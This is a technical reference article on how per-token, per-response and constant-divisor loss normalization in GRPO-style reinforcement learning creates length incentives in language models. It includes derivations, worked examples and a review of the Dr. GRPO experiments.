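# Per-token and per-sequence loss normalization in reinforcement learning, and the length incentives they create

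## From reward to weight update

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring the outcomes of its actions and adjusting it so that well-scored behavior becomes more likely. Developers use it on large language models that have already learned to predict text, for instance to make them better at solving mathematics problems step by step. Each answer usually receives a single score, but it consists of hundreds or thousands of tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model produces one at a time. The training program has to turn that score into an adjustment for every token. To do this, it adds up a quantity called the loss over the tokens and divides the sum by some number, and the choice of that number is called loss normalization.

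A seemingly minor choice about how to average the loss can change the length of a model's answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practitioners' lessons on reinforcement learning, illustrates this with two runs that share data, reward and settings and differ only in the line of code that averages the loss. One run drifts toward concise answers and the other becomes long-winded.

Much of the discussion concerns Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang et al., 2024) introduced to train a mathematics model at the Chinese company DeepSeek. GRPO divides each answer's loss by the answer's length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) argued that this division makes wrong answers longer, even though the reward does not depend on length. Following one score from the checker to the model's parameters shows how this could happen.

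### Generating and scoring a response

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model. The loop stops when the program draws a special end token or the response reaches its token limit. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, describe these steps in standard reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model, which gives the probabilities for the next token. Appending a token has only one possible outcome, so all the randomness comes from drawing tokens from the policy. The response's length is also random because it depends on when the end token is drawn.

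The reward is the score for the finished response. Liu and colleagues use a checking program with a very simple rule:

$$R = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the response contains the correct final answer}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The rule has no term for style, reasoning quality, or length, although a response that runs out of tokens before reaching an answer scores 0. Rule-based checkers like this are now typical for training reasoning models, but Shao and colleagues first used GRPO with a reward model, a second neural network that gives graded scores. They built its training data from judgments of whether answers were correct.

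### Baseline and advantage

A reward of 1 is less informative on an easy question, where nearly every response earns it, than on a hard one, where few do. The training program therefore subtracts a baseline, a reference value for how well the model usually does on that question, from the reward. It then works with the difference, which is called the advantage.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method from which GRPO descends, gets its baseline from a critic, an extra network that predicts the eventual reward from each partial response. In *Lecture 4*, part of a course on training language models after their initial text prediction phase, Lambert estimates that the critic takes about 14 gigabytes of memory for a model with 7 billion parameters, not counting the working memory that training needs. GRPO replaces the critic by sampling a group of $G$ responses to each prompt and using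 their average reward as the baseline. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question, each at most 1,024 tokens long.

Suppose a group has four responses and only one is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.25. The correct response gets an advantage of 0.75, and each wrong one gets −0.25. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage. If a wrong solution makes its only mistake in the last line, the correct algebra before it still gets −0.25, the same as the mistake. This is a crude way to assign credit, and PPO uses a critic partly to do better, but the errors can be shown to average out over many samples.

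### The policy gradient and why a baseline does not spoil it

Take one prompt $q$. The expected reward is a sum over every response $o$ that the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{o}\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\,R(o)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy. The policy gradient $\nabla_\theta J$ is the direction in parameter space in which the expected reward rises fastest. Nobody can compute the sum directly, because there are far too many possible responses. The standard way round this is an identity from calculus, $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. It puts the probability back in front of each term, and so turns the gradient into an average over responses that the policy itself generates. A training program can estimate an average from samples. And because a response's probability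 is the product of its tokens' probabilities, its logarithm is a sum over tokens. The result, with the advantage $A$ standing where the derivation first puts the reward, is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[A\sum_{t=1}^{L}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})\right]$$

where $L$ is the response's length and $o_{<t}$ means the tokens before position $t$. In words: for each token in the response, find the parameter change that would make that token more likely, add these changes up, and multiply the total by the advantage. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The formula sums over the tokens and does not divide by how many there are.

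An estimate of this gradient is unbiased if its average over many samples equals the true policy gradient, up to a constant factor. Any single estimate may be far off. The constant factor is harmless because the developer already multiplies the update by a step size, the learning rate.

Putting the advantage in place of the reward looks as if it should change the answer, since every response now has something subtracted from its score. It doesn't, and the reason is short. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so making one token more likely must make others less likely. Averaged over the policy's own draws, the token gradients therefore cancel:

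$$\sum_{a}\pi_\theta(a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a)=\sum_{a}\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

Subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the expected update unchanged as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the sampled response, because the baseline multiplies the gradient of the response's log-probability, which averages to zero. A good baseline reduces noise by keeping the update from depending on whether the question was easy.

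There is a condition, though. The cancellation works only if the baseline does not depend on which token came up, and GRPO's group average violates it slightly, since each response's own reward is part of the average. Liu and colleagues show in an appendix that this is no real problem. Their algebra gives

$$R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)=\frac{G-1}{G}\Big(R_i-\text{mean of the other } G-1 \text{ rewards}\Big)$$

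The average of the other rewards satisfies the condition because the policy draws the responses independently. Subtracting the full group average therefore only multiplies the gradient by $(G-1)/G$, which is 3/4 for a group of four and about 0.98 for a group of 64. If the group size is constant, this is equivalent to lowering the learning rate by the same factor.

Dividing by a response's own length is not a constant rescaling, because length varies from one response to the next. The cancellation argument does not cover it either, because length depends on the tokens the policy draws.

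### The GRPO objective

In practice a program does not write out the gradient. It writes down an objective, a quantity to maximize, and lets software differentiate it; the loss is the same quantity with a minus sign. For one prompt, GRPO's objective starts from a term for each token $t$ of each response $i$:

$$\ell_{i,t}=\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)$$

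GRPO averages these terms within each response, which gives a mean $m_i$, and then averages the means over the group:

$$m_i=\frac{\ell_{i,1}+\dots+\ell_{i,L_i}}{L_i},\qquad \mathcal{J}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{m_1+\dots+m_G}{G}\right]$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ compares the token's probability under the current policy with its probability under the policy that generated the response. Clipping removes a token's gradient if this ratio is above $1+\varepsilon$ in a response with positive advantage, or below $1-\varepsilon$ in one with negative advantage. Shao and colleagues also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never gets right.

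Their version adds a penalty term for drifting away from a frozen reference copy of the model. Liu and colleagues leave it out. The penalty protects against a reward model that becomes unreliable on unfamiliar text, and a rule-based checker does not have that weakness.

Lambert points out that clipping never activates if the program makes a single update on each fresh batch of responses, because the current policy is then the same as the one that generated the responses, and every ratio is 1. *DeepSeekMath* used this setting. With all ratios at 1, the gradient of a token's term is $A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, as in the policy gradient. If we also ignore the division by the standard deviation, GRPO differs from the textbook formula only by the factor $1/L_i$.

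### Three ways to average

Token $t$ of response $i$ contributes a term $\ell_{i,t}$, and three main rules for combining these terms are in current use. Response averaging is the original GRPO rule. Token averaging comes from DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO. Liu and colleagues proposed the constant divisor as a correction, under the name Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). They suggest setting the constant $C$ to the token budget and note that other constants change only the size of the gradient.

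The table lists the weight of a token, the number that multiplies its gradient $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. The token belongs to a response with advantage $A$ and length $L$, in a group of $G$ responses with mean length $\bar L$. The advantage may be the plain difference or that difference divided by the standard deviation.

| Rule | Formula | Weight per token | Total weight per response |
|---|---|---|---|
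| Response averaging | $\frac{1}{G}\sum_i\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_t\ell_{i,t}$ | $\frac{A}{G\,L}$ | $\frac{A}{G}$ |
| Token averaging | $\frac{1}{\sum_i L_i}\sum_i\sum_t\ell_{i,t}$ | $\frac{A}{G\,\bar L}$ | $\frac{A\,L}{G\,\bar L}$ |
| Constant divisor | $\frac{1}{G}\sum_i\frac{1}{C}\sum_t\ell_{i,t}$ | $\frac{A}{G\,C}$ | $\frac{A\,L}{G\,C}$ |

All three normalizations divide by the group size times a length, but each uses a different length. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), a paper on training a model to find objects in images, compares tokens from two responses with equal advantages. Under response averaging, a token in response $i$ has $L_j/L_i$ times the weight of a token in response $j$, while under a constant divisor the two tokens have equal weight. For token averaging, *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) derives the total weight of a response as its advantage times its length,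 which matches the table entry except for the common denominator.

Lambert's example has one response of 5 tokens and another of 10. His slide omits the division by the number of responses from two of the three rules. The weights below include it and assume an advantage of 1 for both responses. Response averaging gives each token a weight of 0.10 in the short response and 0.05 in the long one. Token averaging gives all fifteen tokens 1/15, or about 0.067. A constant divisor of 10 gives them all 0.05.

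The policy gradient sums over tokens, so a response with twice as many tokens contributes twice as many terms, each at full weight. An unbiased estimate should therefore give longer responses more total weight. Dividing by a constant does this exactly, provided there is no clipping or standard-deviation normalization. Response averaging instead gives every response the same total weight.

Within one group, token averaging is identical to a constant divisor with $C=\bar L$. But $\bar L$ changes from group to group, so at equal advantage a token in a group that averages 500 tokens per response weighs four times as much as a token in a group that averages 2,000. The size of this effect also depends on whether the divisor counts tokens in the group or in the whole batch. The formula in *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) uses the group, while the code in *What Broke & Why* uses the batch, which usually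 contains many groups, so its mean length varies less.

### A warning about names

The literature has no settled vocabulary for these rules, and the same word can refer to different parts of the calculation. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning models, uses "token-level" loss for token averaging and "sequence-level" loss for response averaging, which it later calls "response-level". Response averaging is also called "sample-level", where a sample is one sampled response. *Balanced Aggregation* uses "token aggregation" and "sequence aggregation", but it also describes the objective as token-level and the advantage as sequence-level, which is true under either averaging rule. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) uses "sequence-level" to describe clipping in GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization), which computes one probability ratio for the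 whole response and clips it as a unit. This clipping is separate from the choice of divisor. Lambert uses "per-sequence", "per-token" and "fixed-length" normalization, and *What Broke & Why* uses "token-mean" and "sequence-mean-then-token-mean".

A reader who sees "token-level" in a paper should check which divisor the formula uses. The names response averaging, token averaging and constant divisor describe the arithmetic more clearly.

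### Reward and reinforcement

The reward is a number that a checker assigns to a response. Reinforcement is the change that a training step makes to the policy. The reward is an input to that change, but by itself it does not determine even the direction. If all four responses in a group are correct, each has a reward of 1 but an advantage of 0, so none of them is reinforced. A wrong response always has a reward of 0, but its advantage is −0.25 when one of the four is correct and −0.75 when three are. Under response averaging, if two wrong answers to the same question have the same advantage, the longer one gets a smaller push per token.

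Shao and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2024. They describe training methods by three components: the source of the data, the reward function, and an algorithm that converts the reward into a "gradient coefficient", which sets how strongly the update reinforces or penalizes the data. They compare GRPO with a simpler method, online rejection sampling fine-tuning, that converts reward differently. The simpler method reinforces all correct responses equally and ignores wrong ones, whereas GRPO also penalizes wrong responses and varies the strength of reinforcement and penalty with the score. GRPO did better on two benchmarks with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the conversion, because the GRPO run also used a reward model, while the simpler method used only whether each response was right or wrong.

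The position of the length divisor in their general formula is telling. It reads

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{J}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}GC_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})\right]$$

with $GC_t$ for the gradient coefficient. The factor $1/L$ stands outside the coefficient, as part of the frame that all the methods share, including plain imitation of human-selected examples, where there is no reward at all. But it multiplies the update just as the coefficient does, so it too decides how strongly a training step reinforces each token.

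## How GRPO's division by response length favors long wrong answers

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero to reason by reinforcement learning, without first having it imitate worked solutions. The model's responses grew steadily longer during training. In March 2025, Liu and colleagues proposed that the factor $1/L$ in GRPO's objective caused at least part of this growth, which many researchers had taken as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work.

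They argue that the division affects right and wrong answers differently. A right answer has a positive advantage, and dividing by length gives each of its tokens a bigger boost if the answer is short, so training favors shorter right answers over longer ones. When an answer is wrong, the advantage is negative and each token gets a smaller penalty if the answer is long, so training favors longer wrong answers over shorter ones.

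### Four responses under three divisors

Suppose the policy answers one question four times. Two answers are right, with 200 and 400 tokens, and two are wrong, with 200 and 800 tokens. The average reward is 0.5, so the advantage is +0.5 for each right answer and −0.5 for each wrong one. The table shows the weight of each token in each response under the three averaging rules, with 800 as the constant divisor.

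| Response | Response averaging | Token averaging | Constant divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 200 tokens | +0.000625 | +0.0003125 | +0.00015625 |
| Right, 400 tokens | +0.0003125 | +0.0003125 | +0.00015625 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | −0.000625 | −0.0003125 | −0.00015625 |
| Wrong, 800 tokens | −0.00015625 | −0.0003125 | −0.00015625 |

Under response averaging, a token in the short wrong answer gets four times the penalty of a token in the long one. Under the other two rules, all the weights in a column have the same size. The columns also differ in scale, but that only changes the size of the program's step. GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which is 0.5 here, would double every number without changing the ratios.

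Response averaging gives each wrong answer a total weight of −0.125. The constant divisor gives the long one −0.125 and the short one −0.03125, in proportion to their lengths, as the policy gradient requires.

### Why a smaller penalty pushes toward length

It is not obvious how dividing by response length could encourage long wrong answers, because they still have a negative weight, and even a small penalty would seem only to make them rarer.

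The answer is that probabilities add up to 1, so lowering one response's probability raises others, and what counts is how a response's treatment compares with that of the alternatives. The identity that produced the policy gradient makes this exact. It holds for any number $f$ that depends only on the finished response: averaging $f\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over the policy's own responses gives the gradient of the expected value of $f$. Response averaging multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability by $(R-b)/L$, where $b$ is the baseline. If $b$ stays fixed while the program computes the update, then

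$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R-b}{L}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\right]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R-b}{L}\right]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R}{L}\right]-b\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L}\right]$$

In expectation, dividing by response length gives the same update as dropping the division and scoring each response $(R-b)/L$ instead of $R$, where $R$ is the reward, $b$ is the baseline and $L$ is the response length. Schwab (2026) gives this result in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, and so does *TSBPO* (2026), a paper on training interactive language agents.

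We can call $(R-b)/L$ an answer's effective score. As an answer gets longer, this score rises toward zero if the answer is wrong, where it equals $-b/L$, and falls toward zero if the answer is right, where it equals $(1-b)/L$. With $b=0.5$, the two wrong answers in the table have effective scores of −0.0025 and −0.000625, so the longer one scores higher even though both have a reward of 0.

The right-hand side of the equation also shows where the length incentive comes from. In the undivided policy gradient, the baseline term is $b\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[1]$, which is zero. Here it is $b\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[1/L]$, which is not zero if the policy can change how long its responses are. Because of the minus sign in front, the baseline term always pushes toward lower $1/L$, and so toward longer responses, whether right or wrong. The reward term pushes the other way, toward responses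 that are right and short. Which effect is stronger depends on the responses, and this is the main subject of the rest of the section.

*TSBPO* gives a small example in which the expected update is exactly zero without division and $(b/2)\,\nabla_\theta\,q(\theta)$ with it. This happens, for example, when all of a policy's responses fail and have either one or two tokens, with probability $q(\theta)$ of two. The policy can't learn anything about success from these responses, but the divided update still makes two-token failures more common.

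GRPO's baseline is the average reward of the sampled group, so it would not supply the positive baseline that example needs for a question the policy always fails. A fixed $b$ is still a fair description of GRPO, up to a constant factor. Schwab proves that when a batch of $B$ independent attempts uses its own average reward as the baseline, the expected update equals $1-1/B$ times the update with $b$ set to the expected reward. Schwab's batch contains one attempt at each of many requests, but the same algebra applies to $G$ attempts at one prompt. The fixed baseline is then $p$, the probability that the policy solves the prompt, and the factor is $(G-1)/G$, as it was for the undivided gradient. The proof does not cover the division by the standard deviation, which also varies from group to group.

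GRPO does not, in general, maximize a fixed length-adjusted reward. The baseline $p$ rises as the policy improves, so the effective score of a given response changes from one step to the next and describes only a single update. Schwab shows that this kind of update is in general not the gradient of any fixed quantity, except for a policy where the gradients of the success rate and of the expected $1/L$ are parallel everywhere.

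### When the push exists and how strong it is

The argument so far compares finished answers, but a policy chooses its tokens before the checker grades the answer. An update can therefore only teach the policy how to continue from text it has already produced, not to "be long when wrong". The following derivation is this reference's own and describes the effect in those terms. It assumes that the program updates on fresh responses with no clipping, and it leaves out the standard deviation.

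Suppose the policy is partway through a response. It solves this prompt with probability $p$ overall, but from the present line of reasoning it succeeds with probability $q$, however many more tokens it produces. If the finished response has length $L$, its expected effective score is

$$\frac{q(1-p)+(1-q)(0-p)}{L}=\frac{q-p}{L}$$

If $q$ is below $p$, the response is going worse than usual for this prompt, and its score is negative. Adding tokens brings the score closer to zero, so the update favors a longer response. If $q$ is above $p$, the score is positive and adding tokens reduces it, so the update favors a shorter one. At $q=p$, the update favors neither.

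Take $p=0.5$ and $q=0.2$. The expected effective score is −0.0015 at 200 tokens and −0.000375 at 800. The gain from one more token is the derivative, $(p-q)/L^2$, so an extra token at 800 tokens gains only a sixteenth of what it gains at 200. The incentive weakens as failures get longer, but it never changes sign. With $q=0$, the expected effective score is highest when the response runs to the token limit.

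GRPO lengthens wrong answers by lengthening what the model writes after signs of trouble, such as an equation that does not simplify or a second attempt after a failed first one. If a wrong answer looks just like a right one until its last line, $q$ stays near $p$ for almost the whole response, and the update creates almost no push toward greater length.

Real reasoning does not have a success chance that ignores length. More tokens can fix a mistake or introduce one. Writing $q(L)$ for the chance of success at length $L$, the effective score becomes $(q(L)-p)/L$, and the division turns out to distort the trade-off in both directions. Keep $p=0.5$ and consider a policy that could stretch a response from 200 tokens to 300:

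- On a poor line, the extra tokens lower the chance of success from 20% to 10%. The effective score still improves, from −0.0015 to about −0.0013, so the update favors the extra tokens.
- On a good line, the extra tokens raise the chance of success from 80% to 90%. The effective score drops from 0.0015 to about 0.0013, so the update disfavors them.

An undivided update would do the opposite in both cases, because it depends only on $q(L)-p$. On the good line, response averaging would favor the 100 extra tokens only if they raised the chance of success above 95%.

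If correctness is unrelated to the response, $q$ equals $p$ at every point and the push disappears. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which uses training on random rewards to probe what a model can do, shows that the expected gradient over coin-flip rewards is zero for any given set of responses. Its calculation uses token averaging, but the result also holds for response averaging because the divisor is fixed once the responses exist. Dividing by length therefore lengthens responses only if what the policy has produced so far is related to whether it will succeed.

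In a less extreme case, some lines of reasoning on a prompt are better than others, but good and bad lines run equally long. The update still lengthens the bad lines and shortens the good ones. But because the average of $q$ over all lines is $p$, the bad lines would reinforce a general habit of making every response longer, regardless of how it was going, exactly as much as the good lines would discourage it.

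### Prompts the policy always fails

GRPO's division by response length creates no length incentive when every response in a group is wrong. The advantages in such a group are all zero, as they are when every response is correct, so dividing them by length has no effect. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) likewise state in *RL in Name Only?* that the signal toward longer reasoning requires at least one correct response in the group.

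In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) ran GRPO on problems their model could not solve. The reward and the policy loss stayed at zero, so the only remaining training signal was the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The length of the shortest responses fell sharply.

Hard but solvable prompts often end up in the same position. If the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, about 66% of groups of eight responses contain no right answer. A line of reasoning that cannot succeed ($q=0$) has an effective score of $-p/L$, so the push to lengthen it is strongest on prompts that the policy usually solves. It is ten times weaker at $p=0.05$ than at $p=0.5$. Dividing by the standard deviation narrows this gap to a factor of a little over four if the group is large.

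This analysis depends on GRPO taking its baseline from responses to the same prompt. Some newer methods sample one response per prompt and subtract the average reward of the whole batch, $b$. With these methods, a prompt that the policy never solves gets a negative advantage, and its effective score is $-b/L$, where $b$ comes from the rewards on all the other prompts. The example from *TSBPO* is realistic in this setting.

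### Longer wrong answers, shorter answers overall

Liu and colleagues' diagnosis concerns response length among right answers and among wrong answers, taken separately. The average length over all responses can change differently because training also changes how many responses are right, as a calculation with the four responses from the table shows.

Suppose a policy can adjust the probability of each of the four responses independently, and each starts at 1/4. One simple update multiplies each probability by $e^{100s}$, where $s$ is the response's effective score, and then rescales the four to sum to 1. The step size of 100 is arbitrary. For comparison, the last column uses the group's mean length, 400, as the divisor for every response, as token averaging would here.

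| | Before | After response averaging | After dividing all by 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of right answers | 50% | 58% | 56% |
| Mean length, right | 300 | 294 | 300 |
| Mean length, wrong | 500 | 528 | 500 |
| Mean length, all | 400 | 391 | 388 |

Averaging the loss within each response makes wrong answers longer and right answers shorter, as Liu and colleagues argued, while dividing every response's loss by the same number leaves the average length of each unchanged. In this idealized setting, that holds for any mixture of lengths. The overall average length still falls under both rules, because right answers are shorter in this group and become more common.

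For small steps in the same setting, dividing each response's loss by its length raises the overall mean length only if right answers have a lower average $1/L$ than wrong ones, which roughly means that they are longer. Dividing every loss by the same constant raises it only if right answers have a greater mean length, which is nearly the same condition. Dividing by length makes wrong answers longer, but it does not make a policy's responses longer overall if its right answers are short.

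*Cliff* (2026), which introduces a method for crediting the correct part of a solution before its first mistake, reaches the condition for the undivided sum by a different route, counting ending tokens. A response that stops by itself contains $L-1$ tokens that continued it and one that ended it. Boosting the continuing tokens favors longer responses, while boosting the ending token favors shorter ones. Because the advantages in a group add up to zero, the net push toward length is $\sum_i A_iL_i$, which is positive exactly when right answers are longer on average than wrong ones. Putting the factor $1/L_i$ back gives $-2\sum_i A_i/L_i$, which is positive exactly when right answers have the lower average $1/L$. So two quite different simplifications agree. However, the count treats every continuing token as a decision not to stop, even though stopping is hardly a realistic option in the middle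 of an equation. It also leaves out responses that hit the token limit, which contain no ending token and nearly always score 0, so they add pressure against length.

Fatemi and colleagues found large differences in length between right and wrong answers. On the MATH500 benchmark, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 3,518 tokens when right and 11,519 when wrong, and Microsoft's Phi-4 averaged 529 when right and 1,107 when wrong. But these averages pool answers to different questions, and hard questions tend to produce answers that are both long and wrong. GRPO compares answers to the same question, where the gap could be much smaller or even reversed.

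The division could still contribute to overall growth in response length, because a network cannot adjust each response independently. If the update reinforces rambling in responses that are going badly, the network may also ramble more in responses that are going well. That is a separate claim, and it needs evidence from training runs.

### Other explanations of the same effect

Fatemi and colleagues accept that GRPO lengthens responses with negative advantage, but they reject Liu and colleagues' explanation. They argue that looking at the divisor alone is misleading because the sum over a response's tokens grows along with it. They are right about the value of the loss, since when all probability ratios are 1, the average over a response's tokens is the advantage $A$ at both 200 and 800 tokens. But training uses the gradient, and the effective score already includes the whole sum. The additional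 terms are part of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)$, which is still multiplied by $1/L$.

Their own explanation, based on the ending token, is true but incomplete. If a response has a negative advantage, lowering the probability of its ending token reduces the loss, and a lower probability of ending means longer responses. But the negative advantage also lowers the probability of the other $L-1$ tokens, which kept the response going. The argument would also work with a constant divisor, so it can't explain why the choice of divisor matters.

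For right answers, they also prove that if two responses have the same positive advantage and different first tokens, then under similar conditions the first token of the shorter response receives the larger gradient. This happens because the comparison contains the ratio of the two lengths, which comes from dividing each response's loss by its own length. The result therefore supports the explanation they set out to replace.

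Samineni and colleagues give the same per-token account as Liu and colleagues, but also distinguish the reasoning from the final solution. The checker looks only at the solution, so two responses with nearly identical solutions may differ only in how much reasoning precedes them. The response with shorter reasoning gets a stronger boost per token if its solution is correct and a stronger penalty per token if it is incorrect. They also explain why training does not shorten correct responses until no reasoning is left. Without any reasoning, the policy may rarely reach the correct solution, so there are few such successes to reinforce.

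Samineni and colleagues see the root cause as GRPO giving every token in a response the same advantage, combined with the scaling by length. *λ-GRPO* (2025), which proposes learned token weights, also traces the length bias to the uniform advantage. But Dr. GRPO uses a uniform advantage too, and without clipping its expected update points along the true policy gradient. The errors from uniform credit average out over many samples, while the error from dividing by length does not. Samineni and colleagues did find that training on right and wrong answers together produced longer outputs than training on right answers alone. This fits their account, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing by length.

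The effect is clearest when training uses only one kind of answer. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that GRPO should favor shorter responses if it trains only on right answers and longer ones if it trains only on wrong answers. When the update contains only wrong answers, nothing offsets the gain from spreading the penalty over more tokens. In an ordinary group, the right answers provide an offset, because the advantages sum to zero and averaging the loss within each response gives right and wrong answers equal total weight.

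In *Fast-Slow Thinking for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning*, Xiao, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained a model that reads images as well as text on Geometry 3K, a set of geometry problems, after sorting the problems by how often the model solved them in eight attempts. Training on the hard problems, which the model solved at most 25% of the time, produced much longer responses and only marginal gains in accuracy. Training on the easy ones, which it solved at least 75% of the time, produced shorter responses and better accuracy. Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to the division by length. Hard problems yield more wrong answers, and the division favors longer responses among wrong answers, so responses should grow until the model solves most of the problems.

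More wrong answers do not necessarily mean more push toward length, because the baseline gives right and wrong answers equal total weight. In a group of eight with one right answer, the right answer has an advantage of +0.875 and each of the seven wrong ones has −0.125. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* also holds that low accuracy lengthens responses and high accuracy shortens them, but says the effect is modest in GRPO because the two contributions generally balance within a step.

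The Geometry 3K result has another possible explanation. On hard problems, longer reasoning may succeed more often, in which case the policy gradient would lengthen responses even without dividing by length. Xiao and colleagues varied problem difficulty but not the divisor, so their result fits either explanation. They also report that plain GRPO training on the same family of models raised accuracy noticeably without producing longer reasoning, although the objective contained the same $1/L$.

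## The Dr. GRPO experiment and its replications

Testing whether dividing by length makes answers longer in practice requires training the same model with and without the division. Liu and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind in March 2025, between GRPO and their corrected version, Dr. GRPO. Their comparison is still the best-known experimental evidence for the effect, although Dr. GRPO changes more than the length divisor.

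### GRPO and Dr. GRPO on the same questions

Both runs started from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba that had been trained to predict text but not further trained as an assistant. Liu and colleagues put each question into DeepSeek's R1-Zero prompt template, which tells the model to think before answering. The questions came from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and the reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. During training, they tested both models on five mathematics benchmarks: AIME 2024, AMC, MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

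Length rose together with reward in both runs, as it had for R1-Zero. Once the reward gains slowed, responses kept getting longer under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On the benchmarks, the Dr. GRPO model's wrong answers were much shorter, and Liu and colleagues report that its reasoning performance did not decline. They plot the lengths but do not state the difference in tokens.

Responses also grew under Dr. GRPO, so GRPO's normalization can't account for all of the growth. Longer solutions may have succeeded more often, as in the Geometry 3K experiments.

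Comparing the length of wrong answers between two trained models is safer than comparing it in one model before and after training. As a model improves, it stops failing the easy questions, so its remaining wrong answers come from harder questions, which tend to get longer answers. The average wrong answer can therefore grow even if the model's answers to each question stay the same length. Two models with similar accuracy fail questions of roughly similar difficulty, so difficulty explains less of the gap between them.

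Liu and colleagues also compared the two methods on Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model that is weak at mathematics. Reinforcement learning with Dr. GRPO raised its average benchmark score only from 3.3% to 6.8%. After extra pretraining on the FineMath mathematics dataset, the same training raised the score from 6.0% to 14.8%. After still more pretraining on questions joined to their answers, it raised the score from 0.1% to 20.7%.

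With GRPO, Llama's accuracy and response length both increased, and Dr. GRPO removed much of the increase in length. Liu and colleagues warn against concluding from the GRPO run alone that mathematics pretraining lets long reasoning emerge in Llama models, since the extra length may come from the optimizer's bias.

### The 43.3% on AIME 2024

The paper's headline result, 43.3% on AIME 2024, comes from a different run. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger model specialized in mathematics, on the harder MATH questions with another prompt template. The training took 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

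AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 43.3% means 13 correct answers. SimpleRL-Zero-7B, another model trained by reinforcement learning without worked solutions, got 26.7%, or 8 problems. But the models differ in much besides the loss, and the comparison includes no GRPO run with the same recipe. The result shows that a model can reach good accuracy with Dr. GRPO, but not how much the length division hurts performance.

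Part of the improvement also came from recovering accuracy lost to a bad prompt template. Before training, the 7B model averaged 26.5% on the five benchmarks with the template used in the run and 38.2% with no template. After training, it averaged 51.4%.

### Two changes at once

Dr. GRPO removes GRPO's division by response length and its division of advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The March 2025 version of the paper has no run that removes only one of them. So the shorter wrong answers might come partly from the second change, which is not directly connected to length.

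For 0/1 rewards, the second change has a simple form. Suppose $k$ of a group's $G$ responses are right, so that the standard deviation is $\sigma=\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Let $\bar s_+$ be the average gradient of the right responses, before any weighting by advantage, and $\bar s_-$ that of the wrong ones. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the group's update under GRPO as

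$$\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$$

Without the division by $\sigma$, the same algebra gives $\sigma^2(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$. In a group of eight responses, $\sigma$ is 0.5 when four are right and about 0.33 when one is right. If the difference between right and wrong responses is the same in both groups, GRPO gives the group with one right answer 66% of the weight of the evenly split group, while Dr. GRPO gives it 44%. A group with seven right answers gets the same weight as a group with one.

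With 0/1 rewards, dividing by the standard deviation narrows the gap in weight between contested and nearly decided questions, but contested questions still count more. *What Broke & Why* overstates the effect when it says that the division makes nearly decided questions count the most and contested ones the least. In a group of eight responses split seven to one, the lone response gets an advantage of about 2.65 in size and the other seven get about 0.38 each, for a total of about 5.3. In an evenly split group, all eight get an advantage of 1 in size, for a total of 8.

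Dropping the standard deviation therefore moves weight away from very hard and very easy questions. On Geometry 3K, training on hard problems lengthened responses and training on easy ones shortened them. The change in weighting might therefore shorten responses if a model finds most of its training questions hard, even with the length division still in place, and might lengthen them if it finds most of them easy.

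The lengths of correct answers would help distinguish the two explanations. Dividing by length should push the lengths of correct and wrong answers in opposite directions, whereas changing a question's weight affects all of its answers. If Dr. GRPO shortened wrong answers but didn't change the length of correct ones, that would suggest the length division was the cause. Liu and colleagues discuss length only for wrong answers.

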